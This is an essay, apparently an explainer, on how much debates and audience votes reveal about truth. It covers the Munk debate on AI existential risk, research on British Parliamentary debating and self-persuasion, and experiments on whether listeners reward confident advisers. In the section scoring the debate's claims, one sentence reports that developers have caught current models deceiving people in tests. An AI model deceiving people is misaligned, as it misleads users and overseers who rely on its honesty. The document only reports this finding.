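A three-point swing is too small to interpret without knowing how many people answered the email. If 300 did, chance alone could easily move the result by five points in either direction. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer. Von Wendt also describes a show of hands in which the people visible behind the stage were almost evenly split.

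Even if the tally is accurate, it doesn't suggest that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive. If a tenth of each camp had switched sides, the vote would have gone from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the published 64%. The same example shows why the organisers were wrong to say, in their notice about The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023), that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. That figure is the net change.

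Observers offered several explanations for the result. Von Wendt, who calls himself heavily biased towards taking the risk seriously, thought Bengio and Tegmark had much better arguments, but that newcomers found them hard to follow. He thought their opponents could rely on familiar ideas, such as that people have always feared new technology. He also speculated that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger made LeCun look moderate by comparison. One commenter who agreed with von Wendt about the risk thought Mitchell's confidence had helped her, and that her warning about science fiction distracting people from present harms sounded like common sense.

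Sceptics judged the debate differently. On MLST, a machine-learning podcast, Tim Scarfe and David Foster criticised Tegmark for giving no credible account of how AI would lead to human extinction. A sceptic who replied to von Wendt thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men. Yet this person had moved slightly towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the sceptic already knew and agreed with. That fits Caplan's idea that unfamiliar arguments move people most, though it is one person's account. The observers' ratings of the arguments closely followed their prior views, so the ratings are poor evidence of what moved the rest of the audience.

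Von Wendt's summary of the debate also wrongly reported that Bengio put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figures were for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If an attentive and sympathetic viewer could make this mistake, many people in the hall may have made it too.

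The table compares the main claims, as von Wendt and the commenters reported them, with the position in late 2026.

| Claim | Speaker | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will remain below human level for a long time | Mitchell | Wrong for much intellectual work |
| Large language models will soon be obsolete | LeCun | Wrong if "soon" means within three years |
| Superhuman AI is possible in 5 to 20 years | Bengio | Window runs from 2028 to 2043 |
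| AI will always be docile | LeCun | Open |
| The existential risk is above 10% | Tegmark | Not scorable |
| The existential risk is as small as that from an asteroid | LeCun | Not scorable |

Mitchell could reply that "human level" should include physical skill and common sense, where machines are further behind. Developers have caught current models deceiving people in tests, but LeCun's claim about docility concerned future systems that he expected to work differently.

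The motion depends on the last two claims, and waiting will hardly help to decide between them. Tegmark put the risk from an asteroid at about 1 in 100 million. Suppose that is LeCun's figure for AI and that Tegmark's is exactly 10%. The probability that humanity survives is then almost 1 under LeCun's figure and 0.9 under Tegmark's, so survival would favour LeCun's by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely to be right would become about 53% confident in LeCun's. A catastrophe would favour Tegmark's figure by ten million to one, but there might be no survivors to use that evidence.

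Earlier evidence could still favor one side. LeCun thought people would not build unsafe AI, while Bengio and Tegmark thought they might. A serious loss of control that fell short of catastrophe would count heavily against LeCun's view, and a long record of safe and highly capable systems would count against Tegmark's. Neither team had to name such evidence in advance.

### Asking for probabilities

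In March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made a case like Tegmark's to a Harvard audience. Audience members gave probabilities before and after hearing it. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who also raised counterarguments. The event was not a debate, since there was no opposing speaker, but Soares and Kestin measured opinion in a way that avoids several of the problems above.

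In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the event to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. About 180 people attended. The analysis uses only the 89 whose two answers could be paired, so a shift could not result from people leaving early, as it might have at Jane Street. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

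| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The groups began with similar estimates, so the event caused the later difference between them. As can happen with unfamiliar arguments in public debates, the newcomers may have heard sound points for the first time, or weak ones they could not yet recognize as weak. The fall in the experts' estimates could help distinguish these explanations if it were larger, but it comes from only two people.

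Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Being surprised by the talk might have led some people to underestimate how much they had known beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with people updating their beliefs, but a persuasive talk could raise confidence whether or not its conclusion was true.

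The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them. The ratio compares the hypothesis that upward moves occurred at exactly this rate with the hypothesis that both directions were equally likely. It is therefore strong evidence that the event raised people's estimates, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The ratio is also as large as it can be, because the rate was chosen after seeing the answers.

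The audience was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5%. Kestin and Soares warn against a direct comparison because people chose to attend an event with an alarming title, AI had advanced since the survey, and they asked the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. That assumption also limits later scoring, because if governments restrain the companies and no catastrophe follows, someone who answered 90% could still have been right.

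## What judged competitive debating shows when sides are assigned by lot

Speakers in public debates usually argue for what they believe, and only one set of speakers debates each motion. When a side gains votes, its speakers may have been better or its position may have been easier to defend. University debating tournaments can help separate these explanations, because the organisers assign sides at random and dozens of rooms debate the same motion at once. Judges decide the result instead of an audience, and there is no first vote, so the underdog effect cannot arise.

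### How British Parliamentary debating works

Most large international tournaments use a format called British Parliamentary debating. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) publishes the manual that sets the format's rules, and last updated it for the 2026 championships in Sofia.

Each debate has four teams of two speakers. The opening and closing Government teams support the motion, and the opening and closing Opposition teams oppose it. The two sides take turns, and each speaker has seven minutes. Opponents may interrupt with a 15-second question or comment if the speaker agrees. A closing team must support its side's opening team and add arguments of its own.

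Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate. The two partners prepare without the internet or help from coaches or anyone else, so they can use only what they already know.

The judges rank the four teams, which earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A team therefore competes with the other team on its own side as well as with its opponents. If the judges put one Government team first and the other last, each side earns three points, so the ranking favours neither side of the motion.

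WUDC asks judges to imagine being an "ordinary intelligent voter", an open-minded person who has no settled view on the motion and "isn't convinced by sophistry, deception or logical fallacies". debateUP's *Liga universitaria* (2025), a Spanish-language rulebook based on the revised manual of 2021 to 2023, specifies that this voter knows roughly as much as someone who (in translation) "regularly reads, but does not memorise" the front pages and world news of major international outlets. For example, the voter knows that North Korea tests nuclear weapons but not what the tests achieved, so speakers have to support any claim about the results.

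Judges must set aside any specialist knowledge. An economist judging a debate about central banks should credit a false but plausible claim about interest rates if the speaker explains it well and no opponent challenges it. The manual lets judges reject a claim on their own initiative only if it plainly contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. Judges can reject few forecasts on these grounds, because common knowledge seldom rules out what might happen in ten years.

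The ranking is therefore meant to reflect how well teams argue, not whether they are right. This rule is more explicit in moot courts, where law students argue a hypothetical case. Under the Centre for Human Rights' *Appendix C Instructions to judges*, scores must not reflect the merits of the case, because teams don't choose their side, and "a team may 'lose' the argument, but win the session". Debating judges do consider the merits, but only as the speakers present them. At WSDC, the world championships for schools, judges decide which team best persuaded them "by reasoned argument" to adopt or reject the motion.

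### Debaters come to believe their side

Random assignment also lets researchers measure how arguing for a position affects the person arguing. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, report field experiments at four international tournaments, in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and online from Amsterdam and London in 2020 and 2021. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions. The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, in each round after their 15 minutes of preparation, and after the debate, before the judges announced the ranking.

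The surveys measured three things. The first was belief in facts that would help one side. For example, on a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. The second was confidence, measured as the probability debaters gave that Government teams would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating the same motion. Because this excluded the debater's own room, it measured faith in the position rather than in the speaker's own skill. The third was how debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause suited one side, choosing from nine possible splits.

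Debaters had a financial incentive to answer the first two questions honestly. For each answer, they received a lottery ticket whose chance of winning a cash prize was one minus the answer's Brier score.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) report in their *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"* that the two groups of debaters gave almost identical answers to the factual questions before they knew their sides, averaging 50.1 and 50.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. After 15 minutes of preparation, the groups differed by about 7 points, with each more inclined to believe the facts that favored its side.

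| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the position (online tournaments) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

Across all four tournaments, the gap in confidence before the debate was 5.9 points. The gaps in factual belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The early gap in donations was too small to distinguish from zero.

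All three gaps were still statistically significant after an hour of debate, and none had changed by more than chance could explain. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a change if the gap in factual beliefs had halved, so it could have missed a smaller narrowing. At the online tournaments, debaters answered the factual questions again on the second day, after arguing about other motions, and the gap was still about 4 points.

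During the debate, the average number of arguments debaters could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they had paid some attention to their opponents. Some of their political differences also shrank. Before a debate, they leaned 4.6 points towards facts that suited a side whose politics they shared, but afterwards they leaned only 1.4 points. Many had just argued against their own politics, so the debate had not reinforced these differences. This is mildly encouraging for audiences, who have no side to defend, although people can converge on a wrong answer just as easily.

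Part of the effect comes from uneven preparation. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. Their method assumes that nothing else influenced both the arguments and the beliefs, and randomly assigning sides cannot guarantee this.

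Among debaters with less experience than the median, the gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points, compared with 4 among the rest. The gap in confidence was about the same in both groups. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. It may have reduced the gap in confidence, from about 9 points to 5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judges predicted the effect but overestimated it for factual beliefs. At the online tournaments, they expected a gap of 10.5 points, and the actual gap was 7.8.

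The effect also varied widely between motions. The effect on factual beliefs about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism was more than three times the average, while for a few motions the effect was close to zero or slightly reversed. Laboratory experiments, such as those where participants bargained over wages or argued one side of an invented lawsuit, have generally found larger effects, about five times as large on average. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because laboratory researchers choose especially divisive subjects and journals favour striking results.

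The lottery also measures how accurate the debaters were. At the online tournaments, their tickets had an average winning chance of about 0.65, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.35. The judges, who answered the same questions with no side to defend, averaged 0.69, for a Brier score of 0.31. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than either group. The questions were hard because few people know the results of a particular European survey, but the judges and debaters could have allowed for that by staying closer to 50%.

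Debaters may be slightly more likely to win when they believe their own side. Those whose opinions at the start of the tournament happened to match their assigned side later received slightly higher scores, though the evidence is weak (*p* < 0.10). Sides were assigned by lot, so chance decided whether the facts favoured the side a debater argued.

A speaker's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that the speaker is right. If 15 minutes of preparation can make speakers somewhat believe a side assigned by coin toss, people who are wrong will be sincere almost as often as people who are right. Speakers in public debates have often defended the same position for years. They may have had good reasons for adopting it, but much of their certainty could come from defending it. This matters most if listeners reward confidence, which researchers have studied in laboratory experiments with advisers.

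### How far judges agree

Rankings are weaker evidence of the quality of the arguments if a different panel would often have ranked the teams differently. Tournament results are not well suited to measuring how often that would happen. *DBATES*, by Sen, Naven and colleagues, describes the judging at the 2019 North American championships (NAUDC). Three to seven judges scored each speech, but the organisers published only the average, so scores of 70, 75 and 80 would look the same as three scores of 75. The judges also discussed the scores before settling on them, so even individual scores would overstate how often judges agree when they work alone.

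Independent ratings would be more useful. In Munich and Rotterdam, Schwardmann and colleagues asked judges for their own assessment of how persuasive each debater had been. They did this to study persuasiveness, but the same ratings could show how closely the members of a panel agree. The weak agreement among Wang and colleagues' three raters is little guide to agreement on a panel, because they rated topics within transcripts and not whole debates.

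Delivery is one known source of disagreement. Sen and colleagues report that the rules once gave equal weight to "matter" (the content of the arguments) and "manner" (how well the speaker presents them). Judges now decide mainly on matter, and some think manner counts for too little. Almost everyone accepts that the two are hard to separate, because good delivery makes the content seem better.

Sen and colleagues also analysed 716 recorded speeches by 140 debaters. Smiling with both mouth and eyes was associated with lower scores when analysed alone, but with higher scores once the analysis included the speaker's words and voice. The apparent effect of an expression therefore depends on what else the analysis includes, which is a reason for caution about Brilman and Scherer's earlier finding that winners at Intelligence Squared showed less joy.

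Trained judges should in principle differ from a lay audience. WUDC admits that its ordinary intelligent voter is unlike most real people, and perhaps unlike all of them. It also forbids judges to credit an irrational argument because such a voter would have fallen for it. A fallacy that persuades the audience could therefore earn nothing from the judges. It is unclear how often the two would disagree, but organisers could measure this by asking spectators to rank the teams before the judges announce their decision. Panels at NAUDC sometimes included newcomers alongside experienced judges, and their scores could also be compared if the organisers released them individually.

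Training in judging also does not teach the subject being debated, as the judges' Brier score in the online experiments illustrates. A panel that agreed perfectly about the arguments could still share mistaken beliefs about the facts.

### When one side of a motion keeps winning

Many tournaments publish motion-balance statistics, which show how each side of a motion did across all the rooms that debated it. When sides are assigned at random in dozens of rooms, differences in skill mostly cancel out, so a large and lasting imbalance must come from the motion, the format or the judges.

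In British Parliamentary debating, the teams on each side average 1.5 points if neither side has an advantage. WUDC's *Motion Statistics* gives the averages for the nine preliminary motions at the 2023 world championships, each debated in 64 rooms.

| Motion (shortened) | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interest | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| Leaving a certain player out of a World Cup squad is in the team's interest | 1.26 | 1.74 |
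| The Pacific Alliance should have a common currency | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| An average person should prefer to be immortal | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| The rise of data journalism at the expense of qualitative journalism is welcome | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| Dominant parties should lose power in developing countries with a history of ethnic or religious tension | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| International intellectual property law does more harm than good | 1.55 | 1.45 |
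| Housing policy should put renters before owners | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| It is better to see the quality of art as subjective | 1.63 | 1.37 |

Some of these differences could be luck. If the rankings were random, the Government average in a single room would be 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 or 2.5, all equally likely, with a standard deviation of about 0.65. Over 64 rooms, the standard error is 0.65/√64, or about 0.08, so the average should fall between 1.34 and 1.66 on 95% of motions. Four of the nine averages fall outside that range, and the Opposition did better in all four. The average for the Taiwan motion is more than five standard errors below 1.5.

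The Opposition also did better overall. It led on six of the nine motions in 2023 and on eight of the nine in NAUDC's *Motion Statistics* for 2024. If both sides had an even chance on each motion, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. The Opposition hears the Government's case before answering it and also speaks last, which could explain the advantage. But speaking last doesn't explain it alone. At the 2023 world championships, the closing Opposition team, which gives the last speech, averaged 1.45 points, while the opening Opposition averaged 1.75. At NAUDC in 2024, though, the closing Opposition did best, with 1.68.

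Another possible cause is that motions often call for a bold change, which is easier to attack than to defend. Whatever the cause, comparing a motion with the others at the same tournament is fairer than comparing it with 1.5. The Government averaged 1.40 across all nine motions in 2023, so its 1.08 on Taiwan is still about four standard errors below that average.

Smaller tournaments give much weaker evidence. Edudrift, which holds tournaments for school-age debaters, published results for a 2026 event where two teams met in each debate and 11 rooms debated each preliminary motion. It labels a result of 7 wins to 4 "imbalanced at 50% level", although tossing a fair coin 11 times would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The strongest imbalances are harder to dismiss. Another tournament's *Motion Statistics* records 13 Opposition wins to 2 on a motion regretting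 the European Union's eastward enlargement and labels it "imbalanced at 1% level". Even so, a few results like that should appear by chance among hundreds of fair motions.

### Whether the favoured side is right

A motion-balance statistic shows which side debaters find easier to defend after 15 minutes of preparation, before judges who know about as much as a newspaper reader. This may be related to which side is right, because a side with better evidence should often be easier to defend. But the debaters and judges in all 64 rooms rely on much the same common knowledge, so they will share any mistake in it. Adding rooms measures more precisely which side is easier to argue, but doesn't correct that mistake.

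At a junior event, the Government won 18 of 24 debates by arguing that developing countries should heavily discourage urbanisation, according to Edudrift's *Motion Statistics*. Many development economists would reject that position because cities have been closely tied to economic growth. But the case for it is easy to explain, since slums and congestion are more familiar than the gains in productivity.

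Shared politics could also bias the results. The debaters surveyed by Schwardmann and colleagues averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 (very left) to 10 (very right). If judges come from the same circles, arguments that suit their views may seem more complete to them, despite the instruction to put those views aside.

We can test whether an imbalance points to the truth only if events can settle the motions. None of the 18 preliminary motions from the two championships predicts an event by a date. Most are about what someone should do or prefer, and even "more harm than good" motions have no agreed measure. The people who choose motions also try to make them balanced, so they tend to avoid questions on which the evidence clearly favours one side. A link between winning and truth would be easiest to see on those questions.

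Schwardmann and colleagues could use their tournament experiments for a partial first test of whether teams do better when more of the facts are on their side, because they have the judges' rankings and factual statements with known answers for each motion. But a side that is right about a survey result can still be wrong about the policy, and 19 motions are too few to detect anything but a very strong link between facts and rankings.

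Tournament organisers could run a better test by setting predictive motions with deadlines a few months away. Detecting a hit rate of 60% would take about 194 motions, which 22 tournaments with nine preliminary motions each would supply far sooner than a public debate series could. Organisers could also ask debaters how likely each prediction is to come true before assigning sides, which would provide a baseline like the audience's first vote.

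## Experiments on whether listeners reward accuracy or confidence

Listeners can find a speaker's certainty convincing even when it is poor evidence of being right. Psychologists have mostly studied this with advisers instead of debaters, because an experimenter can invent two advisers who are right equally often and differ only in how sure they sound.

### Advisers with and without a record

Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research, reports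 that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. Most students thought the overconfident adviser knew more, although both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks.

Those students were choosing the worse forecaster. If both advisers pick the right direction for 16 of the 24 stocks, but one always gives a probability of 0.67 and the other always gives 0.95, the first has a Brier score of 0.22 and the second has 0.30. The second score is worse than the 0.25 an adviser would get by answering 0.5 every time.

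Price et al. explain the preference by a "confidence heuristic", in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This assumption is sensible when advisers have nothing to gain by exaggerating, because people are often surer of things they know, but it is much less sensible in a debate. If 80% of debaters who are right and 75% of those who are wrong sound certain, then sounding certain has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. It should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that a debater is right from 50% to about 52%.

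Confidence can make speakers less credible when listeners learn that they made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) reports an experiment in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript (see Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, for the design). The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions had wrongly said that a campus thief left the victim's room an hour and a half before the time the victim gave. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the unsure one more credible when there was. In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident, and switched to the less confident one after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day.

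The error in the first experiment was unrelated to the thief's identity, but it gave the students a little evidence of how far they could trust the witness's certainty, and they applied it to the rest of the testimony. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney likewise conclude that once people have evidence of how well a witness's confidence matches their accuracy, they judge the witness by that match.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when such evidence is missing. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their guesses. They could win lottery tickets for accuracy, and they knew that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. The fictional advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident, and were either right about all of the first five photographs or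 wrong about all of them.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. They rated the confident adviser who was always right most credible, with an average of 4.00, and the confident adviser who was always wrong least credible, with 2.23. An unsure adviser who was always wrong averaged 2.84. Participants moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's estimates and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's, and the adviser's confidence did not significantly affect how far they moved.

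The second study had 377 participants and varied whether they could see how the adviser had done. One group saw this for free, another never saw it, and a third could pay to see it.

| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

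When participants could not see advisers' records, they moved about equally far towards advisers who were always right (77%) and those who were always wrong (79%). Since they could not tell the two apart, it was reasonable to give confidence some weight, but they followed confident advisers almost all the way. They were more cautious when rating advisers than when following them. They rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 when they could not see the adviser's record and 4.41 when they could, but moved about as far in both cases.

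The results from the group that could buy information are more worrying. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one, so confidence discouraged the checking that could have shown it was unjustified. Those who bought nothing moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards unsure ones, while buyers moved about two thirds of the way towards both. Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers may have differed from the others to begin with. The price was also high, because checking an adviser on one photograph cost one lottery ticket when a participant could win at most two on it, and the answer arrived too late to help with that photograph.

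An audience voting on a predictive motion has no feedback on the prediction, because the outcome is not yet known. Organisers could still give it feedback on the speakers by collecting and scoring each debater's earlier forecasts and publishing the results. The Sah experiment suggests that many audience members would not look up these records if they had to do it themselves, especially for the most confident debaters.

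### Confidence that leaves no record

Even a published record may not expose a speaker who conveys confidence through manner rather than words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces, with a prize at stake. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read statements in which the candidates assessed their own scores in a practice round. Others watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the candidates only talked about their backgrounds. In the videos, the confident candidate sprawled across neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched and spoke softly.

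At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. They then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among the readers but only to 67% among the viewers. A repeat of the experiment with 201 people and an age-guessing task gave nearly the same result.

Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. A low score disproves a candidate's claim to have done better than most people, but a firm voice and an open posture do not commit the candidate to any particular score. Consistent with this, they found that a confident manner did hurt candidates when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. The viewers' choice was not obviously foolish, since the confident man on the video had never said that he did well. But both men had done badly at the task for which the viewers were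 choosing a partner, so his posture was no reason to prefer him.

Debaters often express confidence both in what they say and in how they say it. Brilman and Scherer's model predicted winners largely from voices and faces, which suggests that manner and votes are linked. A debater can also keep the motion vague while sounding certain, so even a listener who remembers the debate ten years later will have little basis for saying the speaker was wrong.

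### Whether admitting uncertainty costs an adviser anything

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found in 11 studies with 4,806 participants that speakers do not have to feign certainty to be heard. Many of the participants predicted the results of that day's sports games after receiving advice based on betting markets. Gaertig and Simmons separately varied how confident the advisers seemed and how certain the advice was, which earlier research had tended to mix together. An adviser might or might not begin with "I am not sure", and the advice could be that the Chicago Cubs would win, that they were more likely to win, or that they had a 57% chance.

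Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) mentions one exception: people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people were at least as likely to take the advice when it included a confidence interval, and sometimes more likely.

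This seems to contradict Price et al., whose students preferred the adviser with more extreme probabilities. The tasks may explain the difference. People know that a baseball game can go either way, so an adviser who flatly predicts the winner is claiming something no one could know, while one who says 57% seems to have calculated the odds. Both of Price et al.'s stock advisers gave probabilities, so the students could not reward one of them for admitting uncertainty. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that the audience also matters, because reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. An adviser who makes several predictions can appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as their confidence varies more from one prediction to the next.

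A debater who gave the motion a 60% chance might therefore lose fewer votes than most debaters fear, particularly if they explained the figure and made firmer claims elsewhere in the speech. But the advisers in these experiments had no opponent, and in a debate the other side would keep reminding the audience of the remaining 40%. None of these studies tested whether audiences still accept a stated probability after an opponent attacks it this way, though such a test would be inexpensive.

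### Pundits and their followers

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, looked for the same preference among people choosing whom to follow on Twitter, rather than among laboratory participants who meet an adviser for a few minutes. They chose sport because a game has a clear result on a known date, whereas someone who recommends a stock can always ask for more time. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned a team or its city. A program picked out 1.6 million predictions and scored the confidence of each by the strength of its verb, so predicting that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, but predicting that it would "beat" them did not.

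They then estimated how accuracy and confidence were related to an account's number of followers, allowing for its age, its activity and other differences.

| | Always right | Always confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professional pundits | +3.5% followers | +17% followers |
| Amateur pundits | +7% followers | +20% followers |

Amateurs showed the same pattern as professionals, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because television networks hire people who sound confident. Smith and Wooten conclude that the public itself wants confidence.

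The data can't establish that confidence attracts followers. The study compared accounts with one another and did not change how anyone tweeted, so popular accounts may have become bolder because they were popular, or funny and energetic people may use stronger verbs and also be more fun to follow. It is also unclear whether fans were wrong to pay so little attention to accuracy. The sports network ESPN made 27 of the predictions and got 41% right. Someone who tossed a coin for 27 separate games would do at least that badly about one time in five, so a single playoff season reveals very little about who predicts well. Fans can also reasonably follow a sports account for entertainment, and they lose nothing when its predictions are wrong.

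The records were public, but a fan would have had to search for old tweets and add up the results, so most followers were in the same position as Sah's participants who had to pay. Political commentators often make even fewer forecasts that can be checked. *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (2013) examined transcripts of 32 hours of Australian political television from the three months before the 2007 and 2010 federal elections. It found only 20 forecasts that events could have proved wrong, because most pundits qualified their predictions so heavily. Thirteen of the 20 were correct, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about 13% of the time. Philip Tetlock found that famous experts tend to forecast slightly worse than obscure ones, which is consistent with a market in which viewers rarely learn how accurate experts' forecasts are.

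Hedging of this kind differs from the numerical probabilities that Gaertig and Simmons tested. A pundit who says that the government could well be in trouble if the mood doesn't change can sound authoritative without making a prediction that viewers can score for accuracy.

### When the right answer spreads

The experiments with advisers give listeners very little to reason about. An adviser states a weight or a probability, and the participant decides how much to trust it. Debaters give reasons, and there is good evidence that reasons can sway listeners more than confidence does when listeners can follow the reasoning.

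In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5. The researchers gave 42 students in Paris three such puzzles, then showed them a printed argument that another student had made. Printing removed any tone of voice, and none of the arguments contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

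A second puzzle was harder. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer online, 65 changed their minds after reading the argument for yes. The more confident half were no less likely to do so than the less confident half (42% and 36%). None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle were persuaded to change their answer.

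The most telling check changed only the puzzle's question, to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which can't be determined. The researchers showed participants the same argument for "yes", with the same wording, although it was no longer valid. It persuaded only one of the 26 participants who had the right answer. Participants were evidently following the logic and not just responding to an argument that sounded clever.

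The same held in conversation. Trouche and colleagues had Swiss students try the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where at least one member had solved it alone, the group adopted the right answer, including four in which somebody with a wrong answer had been the most confident. (The researchers left out one group that had a solver but rejected "yes" on the grounds that a widow may be neither married nor unmarried.)

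Even on such problems, people sometimes follow a confident partner who is wrong. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people did easy mathematics. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it, because people sometimes guess the right answer, especially in multiple-choice tests, and then have no argument to offer for it.

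Argument also helps correct answers spread in groups the size of a small debate audience. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a puzzle spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only see one another's answers. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, ran a similar experiment at science fairs in 11 French towns. The 1,958 participants, in groups averaging 59 people, first thought about a question in silence, then discussed it with the people sitting around them.

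| Question | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle about who is looking at whom | 12% correct | 84% correct |
| A French version of the bat and ball | 41% correct | 91% correct |
| Number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73) | Average error 55 | Average error 48 |
| Goals scored at the 2010 football World Cup (145) | Average error 96 | Average error 52 |

A majority of members had the right answer to the puzzles in only 2 of 13 groups before the discussion, but in all 13 afterwards. On these questions, trusting the side that gained the most support would have worked very well.

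### What happens when nobody can prove the answer

The gains were smaller and less regular for the two factual questions. On the lifts, most people began far too low and moved up a little. On the World Cup, discussion brought people with extreme guesses closer to the truth but did not consistently improve each group's average guess. For example, if two people guess 100 and 190 goals and then settle on 130 and 160, each is much closer to 145, but their average is 145 both times.

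Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, got a stronger result with a live crowd of 5,180 people. The crowd answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had one minute to agree on each answer. Averaging all the initial guesses cut the error by 52% compared with individual guesses. Averaging the answers of the 280 groups that reached agreement cut the remaining error by roughly half. Delaware Public Media reports that the groups sometimes followed their most confident member, but most often said they had "shared arguments and reasoned together". People may not know why they changed their minds, so their accounts are only modest evidence about the cause.

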